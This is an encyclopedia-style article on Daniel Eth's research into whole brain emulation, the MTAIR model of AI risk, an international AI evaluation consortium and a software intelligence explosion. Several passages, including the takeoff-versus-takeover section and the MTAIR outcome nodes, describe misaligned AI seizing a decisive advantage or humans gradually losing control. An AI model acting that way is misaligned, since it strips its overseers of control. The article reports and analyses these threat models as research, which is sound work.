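# Daniel Eth: career, research and public views on AI

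## Scientific training and early papers on brain emulation

Daniel Eth is a researcher and commentator on artificial intelligence (AI). Eth's work is about how AI might come to match human beings, how quickly it might then improve, and the dangers of that change. Eth's early papers cover whole brain emulation, the proposed copying of a particular person's brain into a computer, while later work deals with AI risk more broadly.

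In July 2013 Eth and two co-authors submitted a paper on brain emulation to the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, which published it in April 2014. A second paper appeared in *Informatica* in 2017, and Eth gave a five-minute talk on it at EA Global London, a conference of the effective altruism movement. Eth's Bluesky profile lists the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, as a past affiliation.

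The best evidence of Eth's training is *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), which gives Eth's address as "Department of Applied Physics, Yale University". The address indicates that Eth worked or studied there, but doesn't specify a degree. Eth reportedly also holds a doctorate in materials science from the University of California, Los Angeles. Either background would help explain why the early papers discuss nanotechnology, which is their most unusual feature.

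### AGI, alignment and the intelligence explosion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI at least as capable as humans at most or all intellectual tasks. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers intend. Eth divides the alignment problem into two parts, which are finding a way to give an AI any chosen set of values and expressing human values in a form the AI can use. It is hard to see how a programmer would express fairness or happiness in code.

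An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that progress accelerates. A system that could do AI research might improve its own code, and the improved version might find further improvements. Takeoff is the period in which AI moves from about human level to far beyond it. Eth distinguishes takeoff from "takeover", in which an AI seizes control from humans. A fast takeoff would make a takeover easier.

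### Emulation by 2063

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think as that person does. In the technical report *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, both then at the Future of Humanity Institute, set out how people might build one. In 2013, Eth, Juan-Carlos Foust and Brandon Whale asked how plausible it was that emulation would arrive by 2063.

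In *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014), Eth, Foust and Whale identify four necessary technologies: a way to scan the brain, a way to turn that scan into a working model, a computer able to run the model, and a simulated body and surroundings for it. The body and surroundings matter because a brain constantly takes in signals from the senses and sends commands to muscles. A model without these inputs and outputs could hardly go on thinking as the original person did.

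Eth and colleagues are most uncertain about whether engineers will develop tiny probes that can gather neural data inside a living brain, and whether the culture around emulation will become cooperative or competitive. They derive four plausible scenarios from these uncertainties. They consider the most likely scenario to be one in which emulation arrives and people use it for moderately cooperative ends, though its probability could still be well below one half.

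AI researchers disagreed sharply about emulation in those years. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, from an online discussion of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reports a survey in which Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. Respondents could pick several. Among participants at AGI conferences, 46% picked whole brain emulation, while none of the respondents from the 100 most cited authors in AI did. Eth, Foust and Whale published in the AGI community's own journal, so they were writing for the more receptive audience.

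### Three routes and the J-curve

By 2017 Eth had gone from asking whether brain emulation would arrive to asking whether people should want it to arrive before other forms of AGI. The *Informatica* paper compares three routes to AGI.

| Route | How people would build it | Main technologies it needs | Eth's safety ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| De novo AGI | Programmers devise algorithms from the ground up | Computing hardware, AI research | Middle |
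| Neuromorphic AGI | Researchers study the brain and borrow key features of its architecture | Computing hardware, neuroscience | Least safe |
| Whole brain emulation | Researchers scan one person's brain, turn the scan into a model and run it | Computing hardware, neuroscience, nanoscale neural probes | Safest |

Other routes exist. Simulating a generic human brain, for instance, would fall somewhere between neuromorphic AGI and emulation.

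Eth follows Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in ranking neuromorphic AGI low. The brain is messy, so an AI that borrowed its architecture would be messy too, and harder to align with any chosen values than a cleaner design. Yet it would not borrow enough from the brain to have compassion or other human values. An emulation might be even messier, but it would keep whatever values the original person held.

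Eth draws these judgements as a graph, with similarity to the human brain along the bottom and expected safety up the side. One component slopes steadily downwards, because messiness increases with similarity. Another stays flat for most of the way and then rises steeply, because only an AI especially close to a human brain contains human values. Added together, they give a J-curve, which dips and then climbs above its starting point. Eth gives no equation, but the reasoning fits in one line. Let x run from 0 for de novo AGI to 1 for a faithful emulation:

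S(x) = a − bx + h(x)

S is expected safety, a is the safety of de novo AGI, b is the penalty for messiness, and h(x) is the benefit of inherited human values, which stays near zero until x is close to 1. Neuromorphic AGI ranks below de novo AGI wherever h(x) is smaller than bx. Few people would dispute that an AI only loosely resembling a person's brain would inherit little of that person's kindness. The claim that h(1) exceeds b, which ranks emulation above de novo AGI, is more contentious, and Eth supports it with argument rather than measurement.

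### One dangerous transition or two

Bostrom gave a reason to prefer that de novo AGI come first, even if emulation is the safer technology. He argued that de novo AGI will eventually be more powerful because it is not limited by brain architecture as emulations are, so humanity will have to live through its arrival sooner or later. If emulation comes first, humanity faces two dangerous transitions instead of one, because emulations that arrive after de novo AGI add little to the danger.

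Eth accepts most of the premise about power but not the conclusion. The number of transitions matters less than how dangerous each one is, and an early transition might make a later one safer. Let p be the chance that humanity safely gets through the arrival of emulation, q the chance that emulations then create de novo AGI safely, and s the chance that biological humans would create it safely without them. Developing emulation first is better when p × q is greater than s. For illustration, if p were 0.95 and s were 0.7, q would need to exceed about 0.74.

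In support of a high p, Eth points out that brains tolerate small disturbances, so minor errors in an emulation might do little harm, whereas nothing gives de novo AGI the same resilience. Psychologists and psychiatrists also already know something about detecting antisocial tendencies in human minds. A bad emulation would be a limited threat at first, since the world in 2017 already had seven billion human-level minds and none had taken it over. Takeoff would probably be slower too, because an emulation trying to improve itself would have to work on the brain's tangled design, which would give people more time to stop it.

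The case for a high q is that emulations would do the alignment work. Given enough hardware, they could think much faster than people. Eth cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimate of roughly 1,000 times faster, and sometimes 1,000,000. They could also modify themselves more easily than biological humans can. Each modification would carry some risk of value drift, though Eth expects emulations to avoid becoming agents they would not want to be. Eth thinks that if the public has a say in whose brains are copied, the early emulations will be more ethical on average than the general population, because more people would want to upload someone better than themselves than someone worse. Some alignment proposals also have an AI learn values from human behaviour and feedback, which fast emulations could supply much more quickly than humans.

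In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson describes an economy in which emulations become cheaper than human workers and take over nearly all labour. Eth is encouraged by Hanson's predictions that most emulations would be smarter, more patient, less prone to mistakes and perhaps better at coordinating. But firms in such an economy would copy the workers who were profitable, and Eth concedes that this could swamp any selection for ethics. He also concedes that fierce competition might lead firms to drop safeguards they could not afford. Hanson's scenario also requires a long interval between emulation and de novo AGI for markets to settle, and Eth leaves open whether there would be one.

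Eth's fallback argument is that if a team of highly competent emulations could not make a safe de novo AGI, biological humans would be even less likely to succeed. This is persuasive about skill but less so about haste, because a competitive economy running a thousand times faster than ours might leave very little calendar time to notice a mistake.

### Nanoscale neural probes

Another difficulty, which Bostrom had also raised, is that much of the research that leads towards emulation also leads towards neuromorphic AGI, so pursuing the safest technology could produce the most dangerous one. Bostrom inferred that it might be better to promote de novo AGI. Eth argues that speeding up emulation is good only insofar as it does not raise the chance that neuromorphic AGI arrives first. His search for a technology that meets this condition leads him to nanoscale neural probes.

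In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth describes nanoparticles or tiny robots that would scan the brain from the inside. They would monitor every neuron in a large circuit at the same time, checking each for many chemical signals. Nobody has built such devices, which might contain ordinary chip circuitry, consist of folded DNA, or resemble nothing that now exists.

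Each existing tool for studying the brain has limits. Electron microscopes show fine structure but destroy the tissue, so they cannot record activity. Magnetic resonance imaging leaves the brain intact, but its resolution is too low. A patch clamp, a fine glass electrode pressed against a cell, records from single neurons or small groups but not large circuits.

Sandberg and Bostrom did not think nanotechnology was necessary for brain emulation. In Eth's account of their plan, many automated microscopes would scan brain tissue in parallel, and laboratory experiments, such as tests on neurons in a dish, would show how the parts behave. Researchers would build a model from the scans and experiments, see where it failed, design new experiments and repeat the cycle until the model was good enough.

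Eth is "very doubtful" that this would capture enough detail. Neurons compute inside their cell bodies, axons and dendrites, so they are more than simple switches that pass spikes along passive wires. About 10 common neurotransmitters and 200 less common neuromodulators carry signals between them. Neurons also influence one another without synapses, through local electric fields and drifting chemicals, and the glial cells around them affect transmission too. Most of these findings surprised scientists, and Eth expects more surprises. Since biological systems can behave quite differently in a dish and in a living body, Eth concludes that researchers will have to study the brain's activity at the nanoscale, in vivo.

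The evidence shows that important processing happens at a very small scale. It is less clear whether anyone must record that processing throughout a living brain, because scientists might learn the rules from samples and apply them to a structural scan. The neuroscientist Randal Koene took roughly that position in a 2014 interview with MIRI, *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*. He thought emulation would probably require recording a great deal of brain activity, which supports Eth's view. He thought it less likely to require a map of every protein or molecule in the brain, and expected researchers to study those thoroughly in representative parts instead, which is closer to Sandberg and Bostrom's view.

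One reader of Eth's forum post suggested avoiding the scan altogether by connecting an artificial cortex to a living brain and letting functions and memories move across gradually as the biological tissue failed. The two halves of the brain communicate through only about 100 million connections, so the link might not be impossibly large. Eth replied that engineers would still need to understand in detail how the person's brain processes information. Otherwise the result might be intelligent but behave unlike the person, and would be better described as neuromorphic AGI. The link would probably need nanotechnology, and the ethical and regulatory hurdles looked immense.

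Another reader pointed to a published method already under development and said that nanotechnology is rarely the most practical way to probe small things. Eth replied that anything with working parts between 1 and 100 nanometres is nanotechnology, including much of biotechnology. This definition is standard, but it makes the original claim easier to satisfy. If ordinary biotechnology counts, emulation may need nanotechnology but not the swarm of probes Eth has in mind.

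If the probes are necessary, they would still help neuromorphic AGI to some extent, and could bring it forward relative to de novo AGI. Eth replies that speeding up a technology by a few years changes which one arrives first only if the two would otherwise have arrived within a few years of each other. Emulation and neuromorphic AGI draw on much the same science and will probably arrive close together, while de novo AGI could arrive much earlier or much later than either. The probes would therefore be more likely to put emulation ahead of neuromorphic AGI than to put neuromorphic AGI ahead of de novo AGI, so the overall chance of neuromorphic AGI coming first would fall.

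Eth argues that neuroscience should not advance far ahead of the probes, and that AI research should not advance ahead of alignment. In both cases, Eth recommends speeding up the safeguard rather than slowing down the risky technology, because fewer people work on safeguards and one more person makes a larger difference there. Vested interests would also resist a slowdown, and calls for one might lead researchers to dismiss all talk of safety as alarmist. If cautious researchers did hold back, they would leave the field to less careful ones.

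### Emulation after the advance of de novo AI

AI has since advanced by the de novo route. Large language models were developed through machine learning, the kind of research Eth associated with de novo AGI, without brain scanning. This has revived some interest in emulation as a more human kind of software intelligence, along with doubts about whether it could arrive in time. At the workshop described in Foresight Institute's *2023 WBE Workshop Report* (2023), Sandberg asked in the title of his talk whether emulation and AI were a "Match Made in Heaven", a race between tortoise and hare, or "Too Little, Too Late".

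Isaak Freeman and a co-author began the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* after they tried to write an article on the subject and found that they lacked the basis for half their claims. They list several techniques that have changed the field since the 2008 roadmap, including expansion microscopy, which swells tissue to make fine details visible, and optogenetics, which uses light to control genetically altered neurons. They also estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work on brain emulation.

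Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes newer tools for tracing neurons. The nonprofit E11 Bio has developed protein barcodes that make each neuron light up in a distinct colour. Google Research's PATHFINDER uses AI to proofread traced neurons, at about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. At that rate, a single process would take about 14,900 hours, or 1.7 years, to proofread one cubic millimetre, and a human brain contains more than a million cubic millimetres. Massive parallel computing could reduce that time, and the essay's author expects a human emulation within decades, though not in the next few years. These tools map structure, as Sandberg and Bostrom's programme requires, but they do not record the chemical activity in a living brain, which Eth thought essential, so the dispute over nanotechnology is still open.

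Eth's reasoning about close races now weakens the case for the probes, because de novo AI is so far ahead that achieving emulation several years sooner would probably not change which form of AGI comes first.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* challenges the 2017 paper more directly. It argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work and are not obviously more trustworthy. In terms of the J-curve, the second point casts doubt on whether h(1) exceeds b. The assessment also bears on Eth's hope that emulations could teach human values to an AI, since researchers may be able to learn the same things more easily from living people and language models. The shortage of human data and feedback looked like a serious limit in 2017. Models trained on vast amounts of human writing have made it look less serious, although a model that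 can describe human values does not necessarily act on them.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* challenges Eth's condition about neuromorphic AGI. It argues that partial emulations must come before a whole one, and that they would give AI developers dangerous capabilities. Eth had seen this danger and hoped that the right probes would shorten the gap between partial and whole emulation. If the argument is correct, a shorter gap would not be enough, because developers could use the intermediate results as soon as they appeared.

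*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* contains a rough estimate that investing $100 million in emulation before AGI arrives would yield a benefit of 0.3 basis points (hundredths of one per cent) per billion dollars. If the unit refers to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe, the $100 million would reduce it by about three in a million. Most of that benefit comes from a scenario in which a global moratorium on AI gives emulation time to mature and emulations somehow make a large difference to safety. The emulation-first path would then depend on the kind of slowdown that Eth, in 2017, thought it imprudent to pursue.

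## Modelling the debate on AI risk with Sammy Martin and others

By 2021 Eth had moved from comparing routes to AGI to the wider question of why informed people disagree so much about the dangers of AI. Eth worked on this at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 to study big-picture questions about humanity's prospects. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, describes a "gradual suffocation" by Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

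Eth was at the institute by July 2021, when it was funding Eth's part in the Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project. The project began outside the institute, with a year of funding from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Eth's job title and exact dates at the institute are unclear, but by October 2023 Eth was publishing as an "Independent Consultant".

### A map of the disagreements

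Eth led MTAIR with David Manheim and with Aryeh Englander of the Applied Physics Laboratory. Sammy Martin, Issa Rice, Ben Cottier, Ross Gruetzemacher and several others also took part. The team explained its model in the eight posts of Manheim's *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021) and then in a summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022). Eth wrote one of the posts alone, one with Martin, and one with Martin and Cottier.

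The project extended a 2019 diagram by Cottier and Rohin Shah of the main "cruxes" in the debate. A crux is a belief that, if changed, would change someone's conclusion. For example, two people might disagree about the chance of catastrophe only because they disagree about how hard it is to improve an AI that already matches humans. The team wanted to show these dependencies and eventually quantify them.

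They built the model in Analytica, a program for drawing diagrams and running calculations on them. Each node stands for a disputed hypothesis or an uncertain quantity. An arrow from A to B means that learning about A should change one's estimate of B, whether or not A causes B. For instance, an arrow runs from the arrival date of human-level AI to the number of breakthroughs still needed, because an early date would imply that few remain. The last nodes are bad outcomes. In one, a misaligned AI or a coalition gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world and causes a catastrophe. In another, humans gradually lose control. Once users enter their own probabilities, the software can sample from them many times and count how often each outcome occurs.

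The arrows cannot form loops. This keeps the calculation manageable, but it leaves out feedback such as AI raising economic output, which then pays for more AI.

### When high-level machine intelligence might arrive

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the model's term for roughly what others call AGI. It means machines that can do almost all the economically relevant information processing that humans do, or can learn to do it quickly by human standards. A collection of specialised systems would qualify if together they could do this work. The team avoided "AGI" because many people think the term carries assumptions about what intelligence is.

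In *Paths To High-Level Machine Intelligence* (2021), Eth starts with hardware. The compute available to a project in year t is its budget divided by the price of compute:

C(t) = B(t) / p(t)

The budget starts in 2021 at the cost of the most expensive AI project up to that time and rises from there. If governments race, it could reach about 1% of the richest country's GDP, comparable to the Apollo and Manhattan projects. The price of computation falls as long as engineers can keep packing more transistors onto flat silicon chips. Forecasters disagree widely about how fast it will fall after that.

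Eth compares this supply with several "anchors", which are rough estimates, by analogy, of the compute needed to train HLMI. Four come from a draft report by Ajeya Cotra:

- The lifetime anchor multiplies the 86 billion neurons in a human brain by the compute each performs in a year and by 18 years of growing up. Eth then adjusts the result because evolution has already prepared a newborn's brain to learn.
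- The evolutionary anchor adds up the processing in all nervous systems since the first neurons, plus the cost of simulating the animals' surroundings. Eth raises the figure in case evolution on Earth was lucky, and lowers it because engineers could run the process more efficiently.
- The genome anchor assumes an AI with as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes, and estimates the training it would need.
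- The neural network anchor does the same for a network that uses about as much compute as a brain.

The fifth anchor, which the team added, extends the trend in how deep learning systems score on benchmarks as compute grows.

Where the 2017 paper compared three routes, the model has seven.

| Route to HLMI | Compute required | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary algorithms | Evolutionary anchor | An environment that selects for general intelligence |
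| Current deep learning with ordinary advances | A weighted mix of all five anchors, reduced by better algorithms | Enough data of the right kind |
| Deep learning combined with symbolic methods | The deep learning figure, adjusted up or down | Symbolic methods that work at scale |
| Imitating human learning through cognitive science | Lifetime anchor | A good theory of how the mind learns |
| Brain emulation or simulation | Set by how finely engineers must model the brain | Scanning, neuroscience, a simulated body, public acceptance |
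| Neuromorphic AGI | Lifetime anchor | Neuroscience of the brain's low-level processes |
| Other methods | Unknown | Someone inventing a new method, at roughly 9% a year |

Someone who trusts the lifetime anchor and thinks suitable data is easy to find will expect deep learning to reach HLMI soon after hardware matches the brain, while someone who thinks deep learning can't reach HLMI might prefer the evolutionary anchor with a very large allowance for luck. Both views fit in the same diagram, so the two people can see which estimate they disagree on.

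For most routes, HLMI arrives when both hardware and software are ready, and the first route to succeed sets the date. If Hᵢ and Sᵢ are the years in which route i has its hardware and its software, the arrival date is:

T = minᵢ max(Hᵢ, Sᵢ)

If each estimate contains random error, this formula introduces two opposing biases. Taking the earliest of seven routes favours estimates that are too early, while taking the later of two requirements favours estimates that are too late. Eth notes both biases and does not know which is larger.

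Eth combines this estimate with two that ignore the details of each route. One extrapolates the automation of work and progress in the subfields of AI. The other treats HLMI as one more ambitious scientific project. In Eth's worked example, nuclear energy, the internet and a cure for cancer amount to two successes in about 88 years of effort, or one every 44 years. The chance of success in any year should then fall as failures accumulate:

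P = 1 / (Y + 44)

Y is the number of years of trying. Counting from 1956 gives 0.9% for 2022. Comparing HLMI with the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions instead gives about 0.3%. Eth called the first example "dubious". It includes only three projects, so a single extra success would raise the base rate by half. The result also changes if progress depends mainly on hardware, because one should then count doublings of compute rather than years.

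Readers mostly questioned particular inputs. One suggested that several species with human-level intelligence might have evolved on Earth without the hands to build a civilisation, in which case evolving intelligence takes less compute than the model implies. The team replied that intelligence, dexterity and language probably evolved together because each makes the others more useful, and that it would take ten or more such species to cut the estimate by a factor of ten anyway. The second point is a good answer, since the anchors are uncertain by far more than a factor of ten.

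The same reader also proposed training a neural network on recordings of brain activity so that it learns some of the brain's algorithms. The team placed this under "other methods" but admitted that their model does not represent approaches that fall between two routes well. This is a more serious weakness, because developers can combine methods and the diagram treats each one as separate.

### How takeoff might go

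In *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, Martin and Eth examine what happens around and after the arrival of HLMI. They describe takeoff with four outputs, which they use to summarise the published views of AI alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano and of Robin Hanson, as well as the view of a generic sceptic.

| Output | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
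| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sudden jump without self-improvement | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic growth after HLMI | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | Ever faster, with full doublings of about a year on the way | Doubles in weeks to months | Doubles in years or longer |
| HLMI spread across many projects | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Software can lead to an intelligence explosion if further improvements do not become steeply harder, there is no ceiling just above the human level, and progress depends on intelligence rather than on physical processes that nobody can speed up. Eth later tried to quantify the first of these conditions with Tom Davidson. Hardware is another path, in which HLMIs design better chips, more HLMIs run on those chips, and the larger population designs chips even faster.

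Martin and Eth treat a sudden jump in capability, or discontinuity, separately. If hardware is the last thing missing, a jump occurs only if a system with slightly too little compute is far less capable than one with enough. If software is the last thing missing, a jump is likely when the final step is a "missing gear" that makes everything else work. Brain emulation is probably an example, since 99% of an emulation would presumably have far less than 99% of the abilities of a complete one. A jump is also likely when few breakthroughs remain, because each is then a large share of the problem. Martin and Eth count up to nine breakthroughs as few and 10 to 100 as an intermediate number, but they had not settled what counts as a breakthrough, so two users could enter the same number and mean different things.

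The speed of economic change depends largely on whether there is an intelligence explosion. If there is one, growth keeps accelerating until it reaches physical limits. Otherwise, the economy moves to a new, faster rate of steady growth. The pattern of the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions would suggest a doubling time of days to weeks, which Martin and Eth adjust for how hard AI is to improve.

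Whether many projects end up with HLMI depends partly on the speed of takeoff, because a project that pulls ahead during a fast takeoff is harder to catch. High fixed costs, secrecy and leaders absorbing or eliminating their rivals also make it more likely that only a few projects will have HLMI. More projects are likely to have it if imitation is easy or if AI systems can trade pieces of code or knowledge.

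A shortened version of the model's chain, with illustrative numbers, shows how a disagreement about one step affects the result. One reader gives an 80% chance that improvements do not become steeply harder, and another gives 20%. Both give a 90% chance that there is no low ceiling and a 50% chance that intelligence is the bottleneck. If these three conditions are independent and the hardware path is ignored, the chance of an intelligence explosion is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 36% for the first reader and 9% for the second.

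Now suppose HLMI is concentrated in a few projects 70% of the time after an explosion and 30% of the time without one. The two readers would then put the chance of concentration at about 44% and 34%. If concentrated HLMI leads to catastrophe 20% of the time and dispersed HLMI 5% of the time, their estimates of the chance of catastrophe are about 12% and 10%, so their initial fourfold disagreement has almost disappeared. The disagreement might shrink less in the full model, because someone who expects steep difficulties beyond the human level will probably also expect difficulties at that level, and this judgement affects many other nodes.

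Eth's two posts on arrival and takeoff give no overall probability for either. The team planned to collect probabilities from experts, but told readers in 2021 that it had not yet reached the formal elicitation or done much of the quantitative work. The 2022 report describes software that can accept such estimates, but its abstract contains no forecast. The team therefore finished a map of the argument, which is useful for finding where people disagree but cannot resolve the disagreement.

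The most searching criticism of the takeoff model comes from the team itself. In a long comment, the team concedes that the model treats intelligence, capability and economic usefulness as a single quantity. A language model's accuracy on a test might rise from 99% to 99.9% with no break in the trend, yet the better version might be able to plan over a year instead of a day, and so run a company. Most of the evidence on how AI improves with compute comes from accuracy tests of this kind, but the economic outputs depend on abilities such as long-term planning.

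According to the comment, the model also omits an intelligence explosion driven by hardware and software improving together, when neither improves fast enough to sustain one alone. It also leaves out the possibility that politics and regulation could slow growth even while AI advances quickly. These omissions bias the model's results in opposite directions, so it is hard to tell whether it overstates or understates the likelihood of a fast takeoff.

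### A consortium to evaluate AI risks

In 2023 Eth worked with Gruetzemacher again, as one of fifteen authors on a proposal for institutions. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argues that the testing of advanced AI was badly coordinated. It focuses on risks to whole nations or to large systems such as finance and supply chains. Few outside organisations tested for such risks, and a developer free to choose its own evaluator could choose a lenient one.

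Their consortium would link developers, independent evaluators and governments. It would set standards, advise regulators and certify evaluators. Before training a large model, a developer would apply to the consortium, which would classify the system as "frontier" or "fringe", mainly by the amount of compute involved. Evaluators would attack a frontier system repeatedly during training to look for dangerous abilities that nobody had predicted. If they found one, the consortium would alert other developers, coordinate a response such as a joint pause, and update its standards. Fringe systems would face equally strict tests but not this continuous search.

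To keep evaluators independent, the consortium might assign them to developers, fix their fees and issue a limited number of certificates for each type of risk. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that fixing fees could require an exception to US antitrust law. They also suggest hiding evaluators' identities from developers, but doubt that this would work in such a small field.

Researchers at Google DeepMind had argued that developers should test capabilities largely in-house, since outsiders know little about unreleased systems. The paper responds that states already let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect sensitive nuclear facilities. This example shows that outsiders can inspect secret technology, but it is weaker evidence that they could enforce rules, because a treaty backs the agency. The paper concedes that a consortium would need a vast number of countries to take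 part, since an unsafe system built in one country could harm the others.

The next steps were to consult stakeholders, hold workshops and seek funding. A shorter version, Gruetzemacher et al.'s *An International Consortium for AI Risk Evaluations* (2023), appeared at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

By 2026 other bodies were doing parts of this work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the second in a series that world leaders requested at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, assembles evidence on emerging risks for governments. The United Nations has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Both are closer to the lighter alternative that Gruetzemacher and colleagues considered, an expert commission modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They thought such a commission would probably not be enough to prevent extreme risks.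 Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, which they saw as a possible partner, has become the AI Security Institute. It tests frontier models directly, but it is part of a single government.

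## The report with Tom Davidson on a software intelligence explosion

Users of the 2021 takeoff model had to judge whether improvements to AI become steeply harder to find. Four years later, Eth tried to estimate this with Tom Davidson, one of the four founders of Forethought. The group began work in mid-2024 and studies how to manage a possibly rapid transition to a world with superintelligent AI, according to its announcement, *Forethought a new AI macrostrategy group*. Davidson is a senior research fellow there and previously worked at Open Philanthropy, which funded the report, and at the British government's AI Security Institute, according to Forethought's page *Tom Davidson*. Eth may have been an outside collaborator, since Forethought's page for Eth lists only this article and no job title.

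### Automating AI research

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI systems took over AI research while the supply of chips stayed the same. They call such systems ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation"), which could do the job of any remote research worker at a leading AI company. "Software" covers everything except the hardware: algorithms, training data, fine-tuning, and the scaffolding of tools and programs around a model. A software intelligence explosion is an intelligence explosion driven by better software alone.

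If software alone can sustain the feedback loop, an intelligence explosion would not have to wait for new chip factories. Sceptics usually object that these take years to build, and that objection would fail. Many proposals for regulating AI would fail too, because they use computing power to measure how dangerous a system might be. Holding hardware fixed is a cautious assumption, since companies would in practice keep buying chips.

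The loop begins when a company finishes training a model. Training takes far more computing power than running one copy of the model, so the company can then use the same chips to run a great many copies. In early 2025 Eth and Davidson estimated that this would probably mean hundreds of thousands of copies for a frontier model, and they expected many millions within a few years. The copies do research that makes the software more efficient or more capable, so the same chips then supply more research labour.

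The first ASARA might need a lot of computation to run. If it needed thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect efficiency gains to solve this problem within months or a few years. They guess that the extra labour would then shorten the doubling time of AI efficiency from about six months to one or two months.

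To show what could happen next, Eth and Davidson imagine an AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, after which the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. If the second doubling takes only three papers, it takes 1.5 months, and each later one is shorter. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so progress accelerates only if the number of AIs grows faster than the number of papers needed for each doubling.

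### Returns to software research

Eth and Davidson express this contest as r, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software doubles when total research effort to date doubles. A gain in capability counts as one doubling if it helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would.

Let S be the level of software and R the total research effort to date. With suitable units,

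S = R^r

Once AI does the research, the amount of new research per month is proportional to the level of software:

dR/dt = kS = kR^r

where k is a constant. For S to double, R must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. The workforce has meanwhile doubled, which halves the time. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

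times as long as the last. The factor is below 1 when r is above 1, and progress accelerates. At r = 1 every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. Below that, progress slows.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. The next three take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months if r = 2, but 24, 48 and 96 months if r = 0.5. At r = 2, the times shrink so quickly that an infinite series of doublings takes only about 41 months in total, so the equation implies infinitely good software by then.

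Physical limits rule that out. Signals take time to cross a chip, and a fixed stock of hardware can run only a finite number of distinct algorithms, so r has to fall as software approaches the best the hardware allows. It reaches zero at that limit, but acceleration would end earlier, when r dropped below 1.

Nobody knows how far above the first ASARA these limits lie, but Eth and Davidson doubt that they are close. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood, while developers used close to 10^26 to train the largest AI systems of early 2025. A system that learned as efficiently as a person would therefore need about a hundredth as much computation, and human learning is probably not the most efficient possible.

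An r below 1 is also less reassuring than it looks. If the first doubling took one month and r were 0.7, software would still improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson consider that roughly comparable to the current annual rate of progress from software and hardware combined, and it would happen when AI was already good enough to do its own research.

### What the historical record gives for r

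People still do most AI research, so analysts can estimate r from history by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has accumulated. Eth and Davidson take most of their figures from Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI. For image recognition, Epoch measured effort by counting authors who had published on both computer vision and deep learning.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Main weakness as evidence |
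|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) | Covers the cost of training a system, not of running it |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | Covers the data needed, not the compute |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 | Seldom uses deep learning |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | The programs studied do not use deep learning |
| Boolean satisfiability (testing whether a logical formula can be true) | 3.5 | Seldom uses deep learning |
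| Algorithms in general | About 4 | Divides 28% yearly efficiency growth by a rough 7% growth in programmers and graduates |

Eth and Davidson treat image recognition as the most relevant field, and mention a preliminary Epoch analysis in which language models did at least as well. They then raise the estimate. Fine-tuning and scaffolding multiply the gains from better training, which might raise it by a factor of up to two. New capabilities, which efficiency figures mostly miss, could plausibly raise it by another factor of up to two. Their best guess is about 1 to 4. Historical estimates are higher for computer hardware, at around 7, and for graphics chips, at around 5, though both may be too high because they include gains that came from manufacturing experience rather than research.

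All these figures come from years in which researchers had more computing power every year. Eth and Davidson lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 to allow for fixed hardware. This range includes values above and below the threshold of 1, and the adjustments that produced it are larger than the gap between 1 and Epoch's estimate of 1.4. The data therefore make r > 1 credible but do not establish it.

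Eth and Davidson's formula assumes that each doubling of effort produces the same number of doublings in output. They support this assumption with experience curves in industry, where costs fall by a constant proportion each time cumulative production doubles, and with economic models in which research effort must keep growing to maintain steady growth. They call this evidence indirect and say the formula is one of the more likely places for a mistake that would overturn their analysis.

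### Experiments that need compute

Researchers find better algorithms partly by testing them, which requires chips. If growth in hardware was the real cause of past software progress, millions of automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

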